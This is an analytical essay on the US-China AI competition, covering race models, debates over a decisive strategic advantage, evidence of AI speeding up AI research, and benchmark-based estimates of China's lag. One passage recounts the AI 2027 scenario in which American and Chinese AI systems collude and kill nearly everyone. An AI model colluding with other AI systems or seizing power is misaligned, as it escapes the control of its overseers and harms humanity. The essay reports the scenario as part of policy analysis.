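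In this model, a firm's incentive to innovate is the difference between its profit after innovating and its current profit. When two tied firms sell identical products, they undercut each other until neither makes a profit. If one then lowers its costs by a single step, a 13.5 percent productivity gain in the numerical example, its profit rises to about 12 percent of the industry's sales. A firm already five steps ahead would add only about 6 percent of sales by taking another. Tied firms therefore have a strong incentive to escape competition by innovating, while a firm with a large lead makes less effort. Aghion and colleagues concluded that a little imitation usually speeds up growth because it brings firms back to a tie more often, but that a great deal of imitation stops growth by making innovation pointless.

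Some evidence from firms fits this picture. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) compared patents with profit margins in 17 British industries from 1973 to 1994 and found that innovation first rose and then fell as competition increased. They argue that competition spurs firms that are level with their rivals, discourages those that are behind, and makes wide gaps between firms more common. They used privatizations and other policy changes to check that competition was affecting innovation and not only the reverse. However, they measured competition for customers, and governments also compete over AI for security and prestige.

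*Understanding Perpetual R and D Races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2008) reports a laboratory experiment on races with no end. In most versions of the experiment, one player settled into an entrenched lead and total investment fell. Theory predicted that small changes in the set-up would determine whether this happened, but the subjects' behavior varied much less than predicted.

### An illustration in numbers

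A simple calculation shows how the length of a lead changes incentives. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for AI. Suppose that holding the lead is worth v = 10 a year, and that both sides discount the future at r = 0.05, so that a benefit next year counts for about 5 percent less than one today. Leads end by chance at a rate of d per year, which makes the average lead last 1/d years. The value of winning the lead is then

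V = v ÷ (r + d).

Suppose two equal sides compete for a prize worth V, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. If one side spends x and the other spends y, the first expects to gain V × x/(x + y) − x. An extra dollar stops being worthwhile when Vy/(x + y)² = 1. Since the sides are equal, x = y, and each spends V/4.

A permanent lead (d = 0) is worth 200 and draws 50 from each side at once. A lead that lasts a year on average (d = 1) is worth only about 9.5 and draws about 2.4. But if the contest restarts whenever a lead ends, the sides have to pay again. They can expect d/r = 20 further contests, after discounting the later ones, so each side's total is 21 × 2.4, or about 50. In general,

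V/4 × (1 + d/r) = v ÷ (4r).

The rate d drops out, so the total is the same however long leads last:

| Average length of a lead | Value of winning | Each side's spending per contest | Each side's total discounted spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 years | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 1 year | 9.5 | 2.4 | 50 |
| 3 months | 2.5 | 0.6 | 50 |

An endless contest therefore takes no fewer resources than a race, but much less depends on any one moment. A safety shortcut that raises a side's chance of winning from 50 to 55 percent is worth 10 to a side competing for a permanent lead and about 0.5 to a side competing for a one-year lead. If the shortcut does an expected 2 in damage, only the side seeking a permanent lead will take it. Short leads thus discourage large gambles, but they can still produce a long series of small lapses. A shortcut that gives the same advantage but does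 only 0.4 in damage is worth taking in both cases, and a side in the endless contest can take it every time. Over 21 discounted contests, the damage comes to 8.4.

### What changes the result

The total of 50 assumes that the two sides are equal. If one side's effort counts three times as much as the other's, each side spends 3/16 of the prize instead of a quarter, and the total falls to 37.5 in both the race and the ongoing contest. The stronger side wins three contests in four. The weaker side therefore has a one-in-four chance of winning a race for a permanent lead, while in a long series of contests it leads about a quarter of the time.

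Patience gives a side little advantage in a contest for a lead that both sides expect to be brief. If one side discounts the future at 5 percent and the other at 10 percent, a permanent lead is worth 200 to the patient side and 100 to the impatient one. The patient side has reason to spend twice as much, so it wins two times in three. A one-year lead is worth about 9.5 to the patient side and 9.1 to the impatient one, and the patient side wins only 51 percent of the time. Patience may still help in other ways, such as making a government more willing to pay for schools and power plants that remain useful through many contests.

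The calculation also assumed that both sides start each new contest level. Suppose instead that the side that held the last lead has an edge m in the next contest, meaning its chance of winning minus the challenger's. Winning now also improves one's position later, so its value rises to

v ÷ (r + d(1 − m)).

When m = 0, this is the original formula. If the previous leader wins three times in four, m is 0.5, and the value of a one-year lead nearly doubles, from 9.5 to about 18. Each side's total spending rises from 50 to about 73. As m approaches 1, the value approaches 200, most of the spending moves into the first contest, and the endless contest turns into a race. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, could raise m. The dispute over the threshold is about whether it raises m far enough.

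In a race for a permanent lead, a side that can raise only 30 can't spend the 50 that the lead would justify, so the limit makes the race cheaper. When the sides compete repeatedly for a one-year lead, the same 30 easily covers one contest. But if the side never gets more money, it runs out after 12 contests, and its rival then holds the lead almost for free. Each side therefore has reason to save and to hope that the other spends too fast.

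The result changes most when an accident could end the competition. Suppose the shortcut with the 5-point advantage also risks a disaster that destroys everything for both sides. A side competing for a permanent lead would accept a risk of up to about 9 percent. A side competing for a one-year lead would accept only about 0.9 percent, because it would gain little from the shortcut and the disaster would also destroy anything it could win in later contests. That favors the marathon view, but the small risks add up. A side that takes a 0.9 percent risk in each of 20 contests has about a one in six chance of causing the disaster.

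In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would wipe out both. A firm that stops keeps the profits from what it has built, though its rival can erode them by continuing, and the danger disappears only when both have stopped. At each moment, a firm compares the proportional gain in profit from going a little further with the added risk. Once the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does, but neither wants to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the model may also apply to the United States and China.

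If each firm can see at once when the other stops, both stop within a definite limit, though often later than a monopolist would. If a firm takes very long to learn that its rival has stopped, both may race until disaster. Doubt about whether the rival is willing to stop at all can do even more damage. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, with an average delay of two periods, every equilibrium ends in disaster if each firm thinks there is less than about a 9 percent chance that its rival is rational, meaning willing to stop at all. Above about 17 percent, stopping first can pay off. These thresholds are low because disaster in the example arrives after one period on average if the firms continue. Faster detection does not always help, since each firm also loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped.

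### Why an indefinite horizon can sustain agreements

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would favor a pause if every competitor paused too. Fudenberg and Koh report that Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Their model treats stopping as irreversible and leaves firms that stop and then restart to later work. When rivals can resume at any time, repeated contests can provide some of the enforcement that companies would get from a court.

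Suppose the two equal sides in the earlier illustration agree to spend almost nothing and let chance decide who leads. Each saves a quarter of the prize in every contest. A side that secretly spends a little wins for certain instead of half the time, which gains it half the prize. If the other side then abandons the agreement for good, the cheat loses a quarter of the prize in each later contest. When leads last one year, the cheat gains about 4.8 now and loses about 48 later, so both sides do better by keeping the agreement. If the lead is permanent, the cheat gains 100 and the other side has no later contest in which to punish it.

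More generally, the agreement holds if d is at least 2r. At a discount rate of 5 percent, this means leads must last no more than ten years on average. The agreement can also survive fairly slow detection. With one-year leads, cheating is worthwhile only if the cheat can win nine contests in a row before the other side finds out. But the threat must be believable, and even an indefinite horizon does not ensure cooperation, because if each side expects the other to race, racing is still its best choice.

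The agreement collapses if both sides know which contest will be the last. Suppose it is the tenth. Neither side can punish cheating in the tenth, because no contest follows it, so both cheat. Since both will cheat in the tenth whatever happens, neither has anything to lose by cheating in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier contest, back to the first. If they don't know which contest will be the last, this reasoning can't begin, and the agreement can survive as long as enough further contests seem likely.

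The approach to AGI could combine both situations, with many ordinary rounds and then a decisive one. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models it as a series of strategic interactions between the United States and China. In such a series, an agreement might hold for years and then fail when one government concludes that the next lead will be permanent. Cooperation broke down in a similar way in a 2005 laboratory experiment by Damiano Silipo, described by Kassab and Xie. Players in a patent race could choose their investments jointly or separately. Those who started level were more likely to cooperate at first, but they stopped as they neared the finishing line.

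## Whether AI has a threshold that ends the competition

A side has reason to take much larger risks for a lead it expects to keep permanently than for one it expects to lose within a year. The dispute between the sprint and marathon views therefore depends on whether AI could give anyone a permanent lead. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough for its holder to dominate every rival.

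AI has a threshold for such an advantage only if four conditions hold together:

- Acceleration: AI capability rises abruptly, or feeds on itself so that progress keeps getting faster.
- Exclusivity: rivals cannot soon match the leader.
- Conversion: the leader can quickly turn its capability into military or economic power.
- Permanence: nobody can undo the result afterward.

If acceleration has a 50 percent chance, and each of the three later conditions has a 50 percent chance when the ones before it hold, the chance of a threshold is about 6 percent. With 80 percent at each step, it is about 41 percent. Very fast acceleration would also make the other three conditions more likely.

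### The case for a threshold

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". In his scenario, companies would then run hundreds of millions of copies of it as AI researchers and fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. This would produce superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, which would speed up military research in the same way. Aschenbrenner compared the resulting military advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which had much more advanced weapons than Iraq's army and routed it while losing a few hundred troops. If AI packs decades of weapons research into a few years, he argued, a lead of only a year or two could make a war just as one-sided. It might even let the leading country destroy a rival's nuclear forces.

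*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, makes a similar argument with specific dates. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within 2027. China steals the leading American model early that year and stays only months behind. In one of the two endings, the American and Chinese systems collude and then kill nearly everyone, so the contest ends with no winner. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75 percent.

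Anthropic's paper *2028* (2026) makes the most developed recent case for urgency in the competition with China. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expects AI to amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" by 2028. American companies have far more chips than Chinese ones, and Anthropic argues that this advantage compounds because more chips allow more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and because AI systems increasingly do the research themselves. It expects people to look back on 2026 as "the breakaway opportunity for American AI". The company thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if Washington stops chip smuggling and the copying of American models. It also expects governments to field new AI capabilities in targeting or hacking "in weeks, not years".

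Yet Anthropic denies that the competition has a finish line and calls it "an ongoing contest for advantage". It thus argues for acceleration, exclusivity and conversion, but not for permanence. The company sells frontier models and would profit from restrictions on Chinese competitors. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in the ChinAI newsletter, accused it of holding unquestioned beliefs and appealing to knowledge that only insiders have. That complaint has some force, because outsiders can't inspect much of what Anthropic knows about its own progress.

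### The case against one

In *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, an essay in the legal publication Lawfare, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that the contest has no end state. Weapons technology has always spread to countries able to build it, and they expect AI to spread faster because software is easier to copy than hardware. In their view, a country could win permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or frightening it into permanent submission. They think officials who talk about winning the race should admit that winning would require this.

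They also doubt that self-improvement would produce a lasting lead. Diminishing returns are normal in technology, and the final limits are likely to be hardware, industry and electricity, where China may be stronger. They write that unless the gains are exponential, competitors will catch up soon after their own systems start improving themselves.

Their essay is less convincing on superintelligence. They concede that its strategic advantages could be enormous, but argue that building it before anyone can reliably control it would be reckless. That may be true, but a threshold can exist even if crossing it would be reckless.

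Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, expects that if American companies reach superintelligence, Chinese ones will follow closely, so the American advantage would have to be decisive at once to end the competition. In his 2025 annual letter, which Sam Roggeveen quotes in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Wang accepts that American reasoning models are better but says that China is not years behind. He prefers to talk of winning "the AI future", which also takes power plants, factories and workers who can use the technology.

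Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, objects that the contest has many parts. In his Foreign Affairs essay *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), he separates the best models from computing infrastructure, influence over the world's technical standards, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one does not automatically bring a lead in the others. He expects an "asymmetric" division in which each country leads in some areas. His account describes AI well as of January 2026, but it assumes that the best models won't become good enough to close the gaps in other areas. Anthropic expects the opposite, with frontier AI speeding up research on chips, biotechnology and materials.

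*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then computer scientists at Princeton, makes the fullest argument against the idea that AI advances quickly become national power. It separates the invention of AI methods from the building of useful products and from adoption by firms and governments. Adoption is only as fast as organizations change their habits, and it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Factories needed decades to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. On this view, even a sudden jump in what models can do would change national power gradually.

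### Is AI progress speeding up?

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organization that tests AI models independently, measured what they call a time horizon, the length of task, in a skilled human's working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and in November 2026 the public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. If the doubling continued at that rate, the time horizon would grow tenfold in a year, to nearly seven working weeks.

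This is very fast, but growth with a constant doubling time is not an abrupt jump, and it doesn't show that AI is driving its own progress. If AI were increasingly speeding up its own progress, the doubling time would keep shrinking, and it may be. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* explains that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 in April 2026. But METR has since changed its tasks, so the drop from 4 months to 3.6 could come from the change in measurement.

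METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, a task that requires judgment, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and works best where a computer can check them. Epoch AI, a research group, found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that the acceleration might not extend to other work. Much of AI research is programming, but researchers also have to choose what to investigate.

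The best evidence on feedback comes from inside Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees, for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic had been improving its models 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as Bot Mutiny reported in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Improvement was measured by an index that combines scores on many tests. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

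The estimate is fragile, falling to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers and ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analyses of the data. METR thought other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take some of this on trust.

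Even so, the finding changed the views of people who had expected less. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic has a formal warning line for when AI doubles the speed of research, and it told investors that it might reach the line imminently. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the company has already reached it.

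Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's article that month, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. It attributed the unusually high score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and investment. In a Financial Times interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. He did not claim that the process ran without people, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026).

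Both statements can be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI can do a growing share of the research while progress stays at the same pace. The October report deserves more weight than a remark in an interview because it came with measurements. DeepMind also has a commercial reason to stress self-improvement. Its strategy chief, Jasjeet Sekhon, said the idea was becoming "a key component of the AI investment thesis", according to The Next Web.

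### When feedback becomes an explosion

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how AI could speed up research without setting off runaway growth. Suppose the first doubling of AI capability takes 12 months, and each further doubling needs twice as much research as the one before. The pace of later doublings then depends on how much more research the improved AI can do.

| Growth in research effort with each doubling | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
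|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 12 months | 8 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Twofold | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.7-fold | 12 months | 13.9 | 16 | 18.5 |

In the top row, each doubling takes two-thirds as long as the last, and the total time for any number of doublings never exceeds 36 months. People call this an intelligence explosion, though real progress would eventually hit some physical limit. The middle row would fit DeepMind's October report, with AI doing more and more while the pace holds steady.

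The bottom row shows how a shortage of chips can slow progress even when AI labor grows as fast as in the top row. Researchers need ideas, but they also need compute to run experiments. If total effort depends equally on labor and compute, tripling the labor with the same chips multiplies effort by only the square root of three, or about 1.7.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took METR's report as strong evidence that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. Readers of the report tended to merge these two conclusions. A doubling of speed from extra labor refutes the strictest claims that compute is the bottleneck, but it doesn't show that there will still be enough compute later. He thought such an explosion "could go either way", and that automation would make progress two or three times faster even without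 one.

Other specialists are just as divided. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on an expert workshop, describes one camp that sees AI's growing role in research as a step toward full automation and perhaps rapid acceleration, and another that sees it as mundane.

Superintelligence might not need this feedback. In June 2026 Shane Legg, Marcus Hutter and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *From AGI to ASI* that large numbers of human-level systems could together be superintelligent. The Chinese outlet 新智元 gave the example in *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026) of a thousand copies that multiply tenfold each year and reach 100 million in five years. *From AGI to ASI* calls a sudden takeoff unlikely but doesn't rule out runaway acceleration. Growth through copies would be gradual and require huge numbers of chips and power plants, so rivals would probably see it coming.

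The evidence therefore supports the view that progress has sped up and that AI has contributed somewhat, but it does not yet show an explosion. This judgment would change if doubling times kept shrinking over several generations of models, at more than one company and without faster growth in compute, or if AI succeeded at choosing research directions. Evidence against an explosion would include Anthropic's progress falling back to its old rate as experiments used up its chips.

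### Forecasts of transformative AI

Forecasters disagree by decades. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026) asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century. The median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record in forecasting contests, said 2047.

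Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), from the group behind *AI 2027*, expect something similar far sooner. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* gives a 35 to 65 percent chance, depending on the forecaster, that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. All the forecasters think an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027.

The institute polled its panel in April and May, before METR's assessment, so the panel's dates may already be too late. But the group's forecasts have moved a lot. In April Kokotajlo moved his date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported little change. Even the group's most aggressive model then gave less than a 4 percent chance that by November AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times faster. In November the group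 concluded that this had happened, and METR's report was the largest single reason. The group's new dates therefore do not independently confirm METR's estimate, and they are subject to the same uncertainty about the hidden evidence.

None of these forecasts is about a decisive advantage. If the panel is right about the date and Aschenbrenner is right about the consequences, the United States and China will compete for two decades before reaching a threshold that ends the competition.

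### Whether rivals could be shut out

Acceleration would make a lead worth more even if its length in months stayed the same. In the top row of the table, a six-month lead starts out as half a doubling, so the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. By the seventh doubling, the same six months cover more than three doublings, and the leader's AI is about ten times as capable. The follower still reaches the leader's earlier level six months later, but by then the leader is much further ahead and may already have acted. Arbel and Tokson overlook this when they argue that rivals will catch up once they start their own self-improvement.

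Compute creates a problem for the sprint view. If chips tightly limit AI research, the country with the most chips can stay ahead, but the feedback is weak. If chips hardly matter, the feedback may be strong, but a rival with few chips needs only the right ideas to catch up. Anthropic answers that chips and ideas are linked, because companies find better algorithms by running experiments that need chips. That answer can work in a middle range, where a shortage of chips slows China a good deal and hardly slows the United States, but nobody has shown that AI is in that range.

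Secrecy is the other way to shut rivals out. Arbel and Tokson admit that some technologies have stayed exclusive for decades, including stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines. These depend on factories, large investments and skills learned on the job, while AI methods spread through publications, departing employees and theft. Anthropic said it cut METR's report to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", which suggests that a few written facts could help a competitor considerably.

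Lifland and colleagues, who expect the fastest progress, think China will probably be able to steal the method for training an AI researcher that outperforms humans, and maybe the model itself. China would still need chips to run many copies of the model. Anthropic estimates that the American lead is at least several months, but such a lead would give the US exclusive capabilities only if AI progress accelerated enough to make months decisive. The case for exclusivity would be much stronger if a well-funded rival knew a capability existed but failed to copy it for several generations of models.

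### What the nuclear monopoly shows about conversion

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from the summer of 1945 until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. This is the closest case to the situation the sprint view describes, because the bomb was an abrupt advance, the United States had already used it twice, and its main rival did not have it.

The American nuclear monopoly did not give Washington control over Soviet behavior. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. That June, Moscow closed the land and water routes to West Berlin and kept them closed for almost a year. The United States answered with an airlift. It had only 13 atomic bombs in 1947 and about 50 in 1948, too few to be sure of defeating so large a country. Using them would also have killed huge numbers of people and might have led to the loss of Western Europe to the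 Red Army.

American leaders also misjudged how long their nuclear monopoly would last. In 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviets tested one almost four years sooner, with help from spies in the American program. A government that expects to hold an AI lead for two years could make the same mistake.

Roggeveen argues that the Second World War would have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the atomic bomb first, but that coming second mattered less in the Cold War. How much power a lead brings therefore depends on what its holder is willing to do with it, and peacetime governments are usually unwilling to destroy a rival.

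AI differs from the atomic bomb in ways that could make a lead either more or less decisive. Unlike a bomb, AI can help design its successor. Governments would also hesitate less to use it, since they can hack or spy with it without killing anyone, and a model takes minutes to copy once it exists. However, China can threaten American cities with nuclear missiles, which the Soviet Union could not do in 1945, so an American AI lead would have to overcome a deterrent that the United States did not face then.

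### What is known of military AI

Cyber operations offer the best evidence that a country could quickly turn a lead in AI into a strategic advantage. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks. The developers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A Chinese analyst wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. But the Firefox developers used the model for defense, and attackers can no longer exploit the bugs they fixed. A lead in hacking may be short-lived if the rival repairs its systems.

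Military hardware changes more slowly. China's military already buys commercial models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, according to Anthropic. A better model can improve such a swarm quickly, but only if the country has already built the vehicles. In their war, Russia and Ukraine both use drones that can find and destroy targets without a human's explicit permission, as Arbel and Tokson note. The drones have made the fighting deadlier, but because both sides have them, neither has gained a decisive advantage.

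How much AI capability will raise economic output is even less certain. Anthropic's economists have outlined several paths for the next four years, Axios reported in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). AI's effect is about as large as the internet's in one path, resembles the internet and electricity arriving together in another, and has no precedent in the most extreme. They think the next year or two could show which path the world is on. If output rose sharply within months of a new model's release, the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect would no longer be a reason to doubt a threshold.

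So far, AI capability has quickly produced practical gains in some kinds of software work, but not on a scale that would settle a contest between great powers. A state that used AI to paralyze a capable rival's military networks for long enough to win a war would provide the missing evidence of a threshold. Success against a weak opponent would prove much less, because the main rival has advanced AI of its own.

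### Whether the result would be permanent

The claim that an AI lead could become permanent has the least evidence. No state has gained a lasting hold over its rivals through AI, and the US monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. The remaining arguments concern what superintelligence might do, and nobody can test them yet.

Anthropic says a commanding lead can sustain itself by attracting allies, customers and talent, which extend the lead further. But the company also warns that the United States could lose its advantage by relaxing its chip controls. The advantage is valuable, but it isn't permanent if a single change in trade policy could undo it.

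A state could make its advantage permanent by disarming its rival, but it would first have to defeat the rival's nuclear forces. Arbel and Tokson doubt that even very advanced AI could do this, because many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks that an attacker could enter. Aschenbrenner thought better sensors could find hidden missile submarines and better defenses could stop the missiles. He may be right eventually, but the leading state would have to be almost certain of destroying every weapon, and the rival could respond by building more or hiding them better. Even an attempt that would fail is dangerous, because a government that believed its deterrent was about to become useless might strike first, and the contest could end in nuclear war before either state gained a permanent advantage.

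Reliable tracking of missile submarines, or a missile defense that worked against a large attack, would be the clearest sign that a permanent lead had become possible. Both would require many sensors and interceptors, which a rival would probably notice before they were ready.

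## How long a lead in AI lasts and what it costs to follow

In 1972 Marshall asked what it costs to lead in a technology and what it costs to follow. By most measurements, Chinese AI developers match the best American models four to eight months after their release, using far less computing power. These measurements can understate the lead and make following look less expensive than it is, because a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability, and leading companies have stronger models than the ones they sell.

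Lead time is how long a follower takes to match what the leader can do today. Nobody can observe that in advance, so researchers take the follower's best model and work out how long ago the leader first had one as good.

### What the measurements cover

Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). To compare China with the United States, it took the best Chinese model available on each day and counted the time since an American model first scored higher, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to about the end of 2025, the gap averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. The longest gap was the time Chinese developers took to surpass GPT-4.

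A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a Chinese company releases a better model, and then it drops. The lag reported in headlines on the day of a big Chinese release is therefore near its lowest point.

Epoch AI also compared open-weight models with closed ones between January and May 2026. This is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, since almost all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed. Open models trailed by 4 months on average, compared with 3 months in an earlier analysis. This used a lenient rule that counted an open model as caught up unless a statistical test showed the closed model was clearly better. Requiring a higher score raised the lag to 6 months.

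Both estimates rely heavily on public tests, which developers can prepare for. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tried to avoid this problem when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It chose nine tests in five fields before seeing any results, and two of the tests used non-public questions. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models that were about two months old. CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

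The gap varied greatly between tests. DeepSeek V4 solved 97 percent of the problems on one mathematics test, against 100 percent for GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another computer language, it scored 44 percent against 78 percent. CAISI is part of a government competing with China, and outsiders can't rerun its private test. But Epoch AI also reports that open models tend to do worse on private tests, so the eight-month figure is probably closer to the truth than DeepSeek's figure of two months.

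Two months later the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about equal to an American model released six months earlier, and on hacking tasks about equal to one released four months earlier. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put the lag in hacking at 4 months on short tasks and 7 months on long simulated attacks, down from 6 to 10 months for earlier open models. The lag may not have kept shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6 to 7 months in October for the next version, GLM-5.3.

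Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and how it compares with the best American models depends heavily on the test. On the 35 tests for which Moonshot published results, it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). A week after the release, the British and American governments published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one of their tests, models had to build attacks using 41 known flaws in browser software. The best American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In another, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take an expert about 20 hours, the best American models reached step 28.5 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17.

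In May, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) treated Kimi K3's arrival ten weeks later as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. But the government tests measured the abilities Amodei was talking about, and their results fit his estimate better than the headline scores do.

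By October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, 3 points behind the best American model, according to the Korean reporter 박 (2026) in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 percent, the lowest on record. Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. These claims are compatible because a gap in scores and a delay in months are different quantities.

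### Models that stay inside the laboratory

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Companies sometimes hold back their best ones for reasons of safety, business or secrecy.

An internal Anthropic model dated November 2026 scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. The comparison comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was answering a similar disclosure by OpenAI's chief scientist. His charts also included internal models dated August and September 2026, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had released none of the three.

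The error in measuring a lead by release dates depends on how long each company waits to release a finished model. Suppose an American company releases a model four months after finishing it, and a Chinese company releases a comparable one after one month. If the Chinese release comes seven months after the American one, the real lead is ten months. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but companies trying to win users with free weights have reason to release quickly.

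A hidden lead is useful for research and secret government work, but it does little for the wider economy because other companies can't use a model that nobody sells. A hidden lead also lasts longer, since competitors can't study the model's answers.

### How large the gap is at any moment

How much ability a lag represents depends on how fast the leader is improving. If ability doubles every T months, a leader with a lag of L months behind it is ahead by a factor of

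2^(L/T).

| Lag | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.2 times |
| 7 months | 1.5 times | 2.2 times | 3.8 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 4 times | 10 times |

The last column uses METR's current doubling time for time horizons. If the best public model handles 27-hour tasks and the follower is seven months behind, the follower's model handles tasks of about 7 hours. After another year at the same pace, the two models would handle tasks of about 270 and 70 hours. The lag would still be seven months and the leader's time horizon would still be 3.8 times the follower's, but the difference would have grown from 20 hours to 200.

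The ECI shows the same effect on a different scale. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. (Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before answering.) A seven-month lag is worth about 8 points at the faster pace and 3.5 at the slower one, so followers can stay the same number of months behind and still fall further behind in ability. In early 2026, the average gap between open and closed models was also 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

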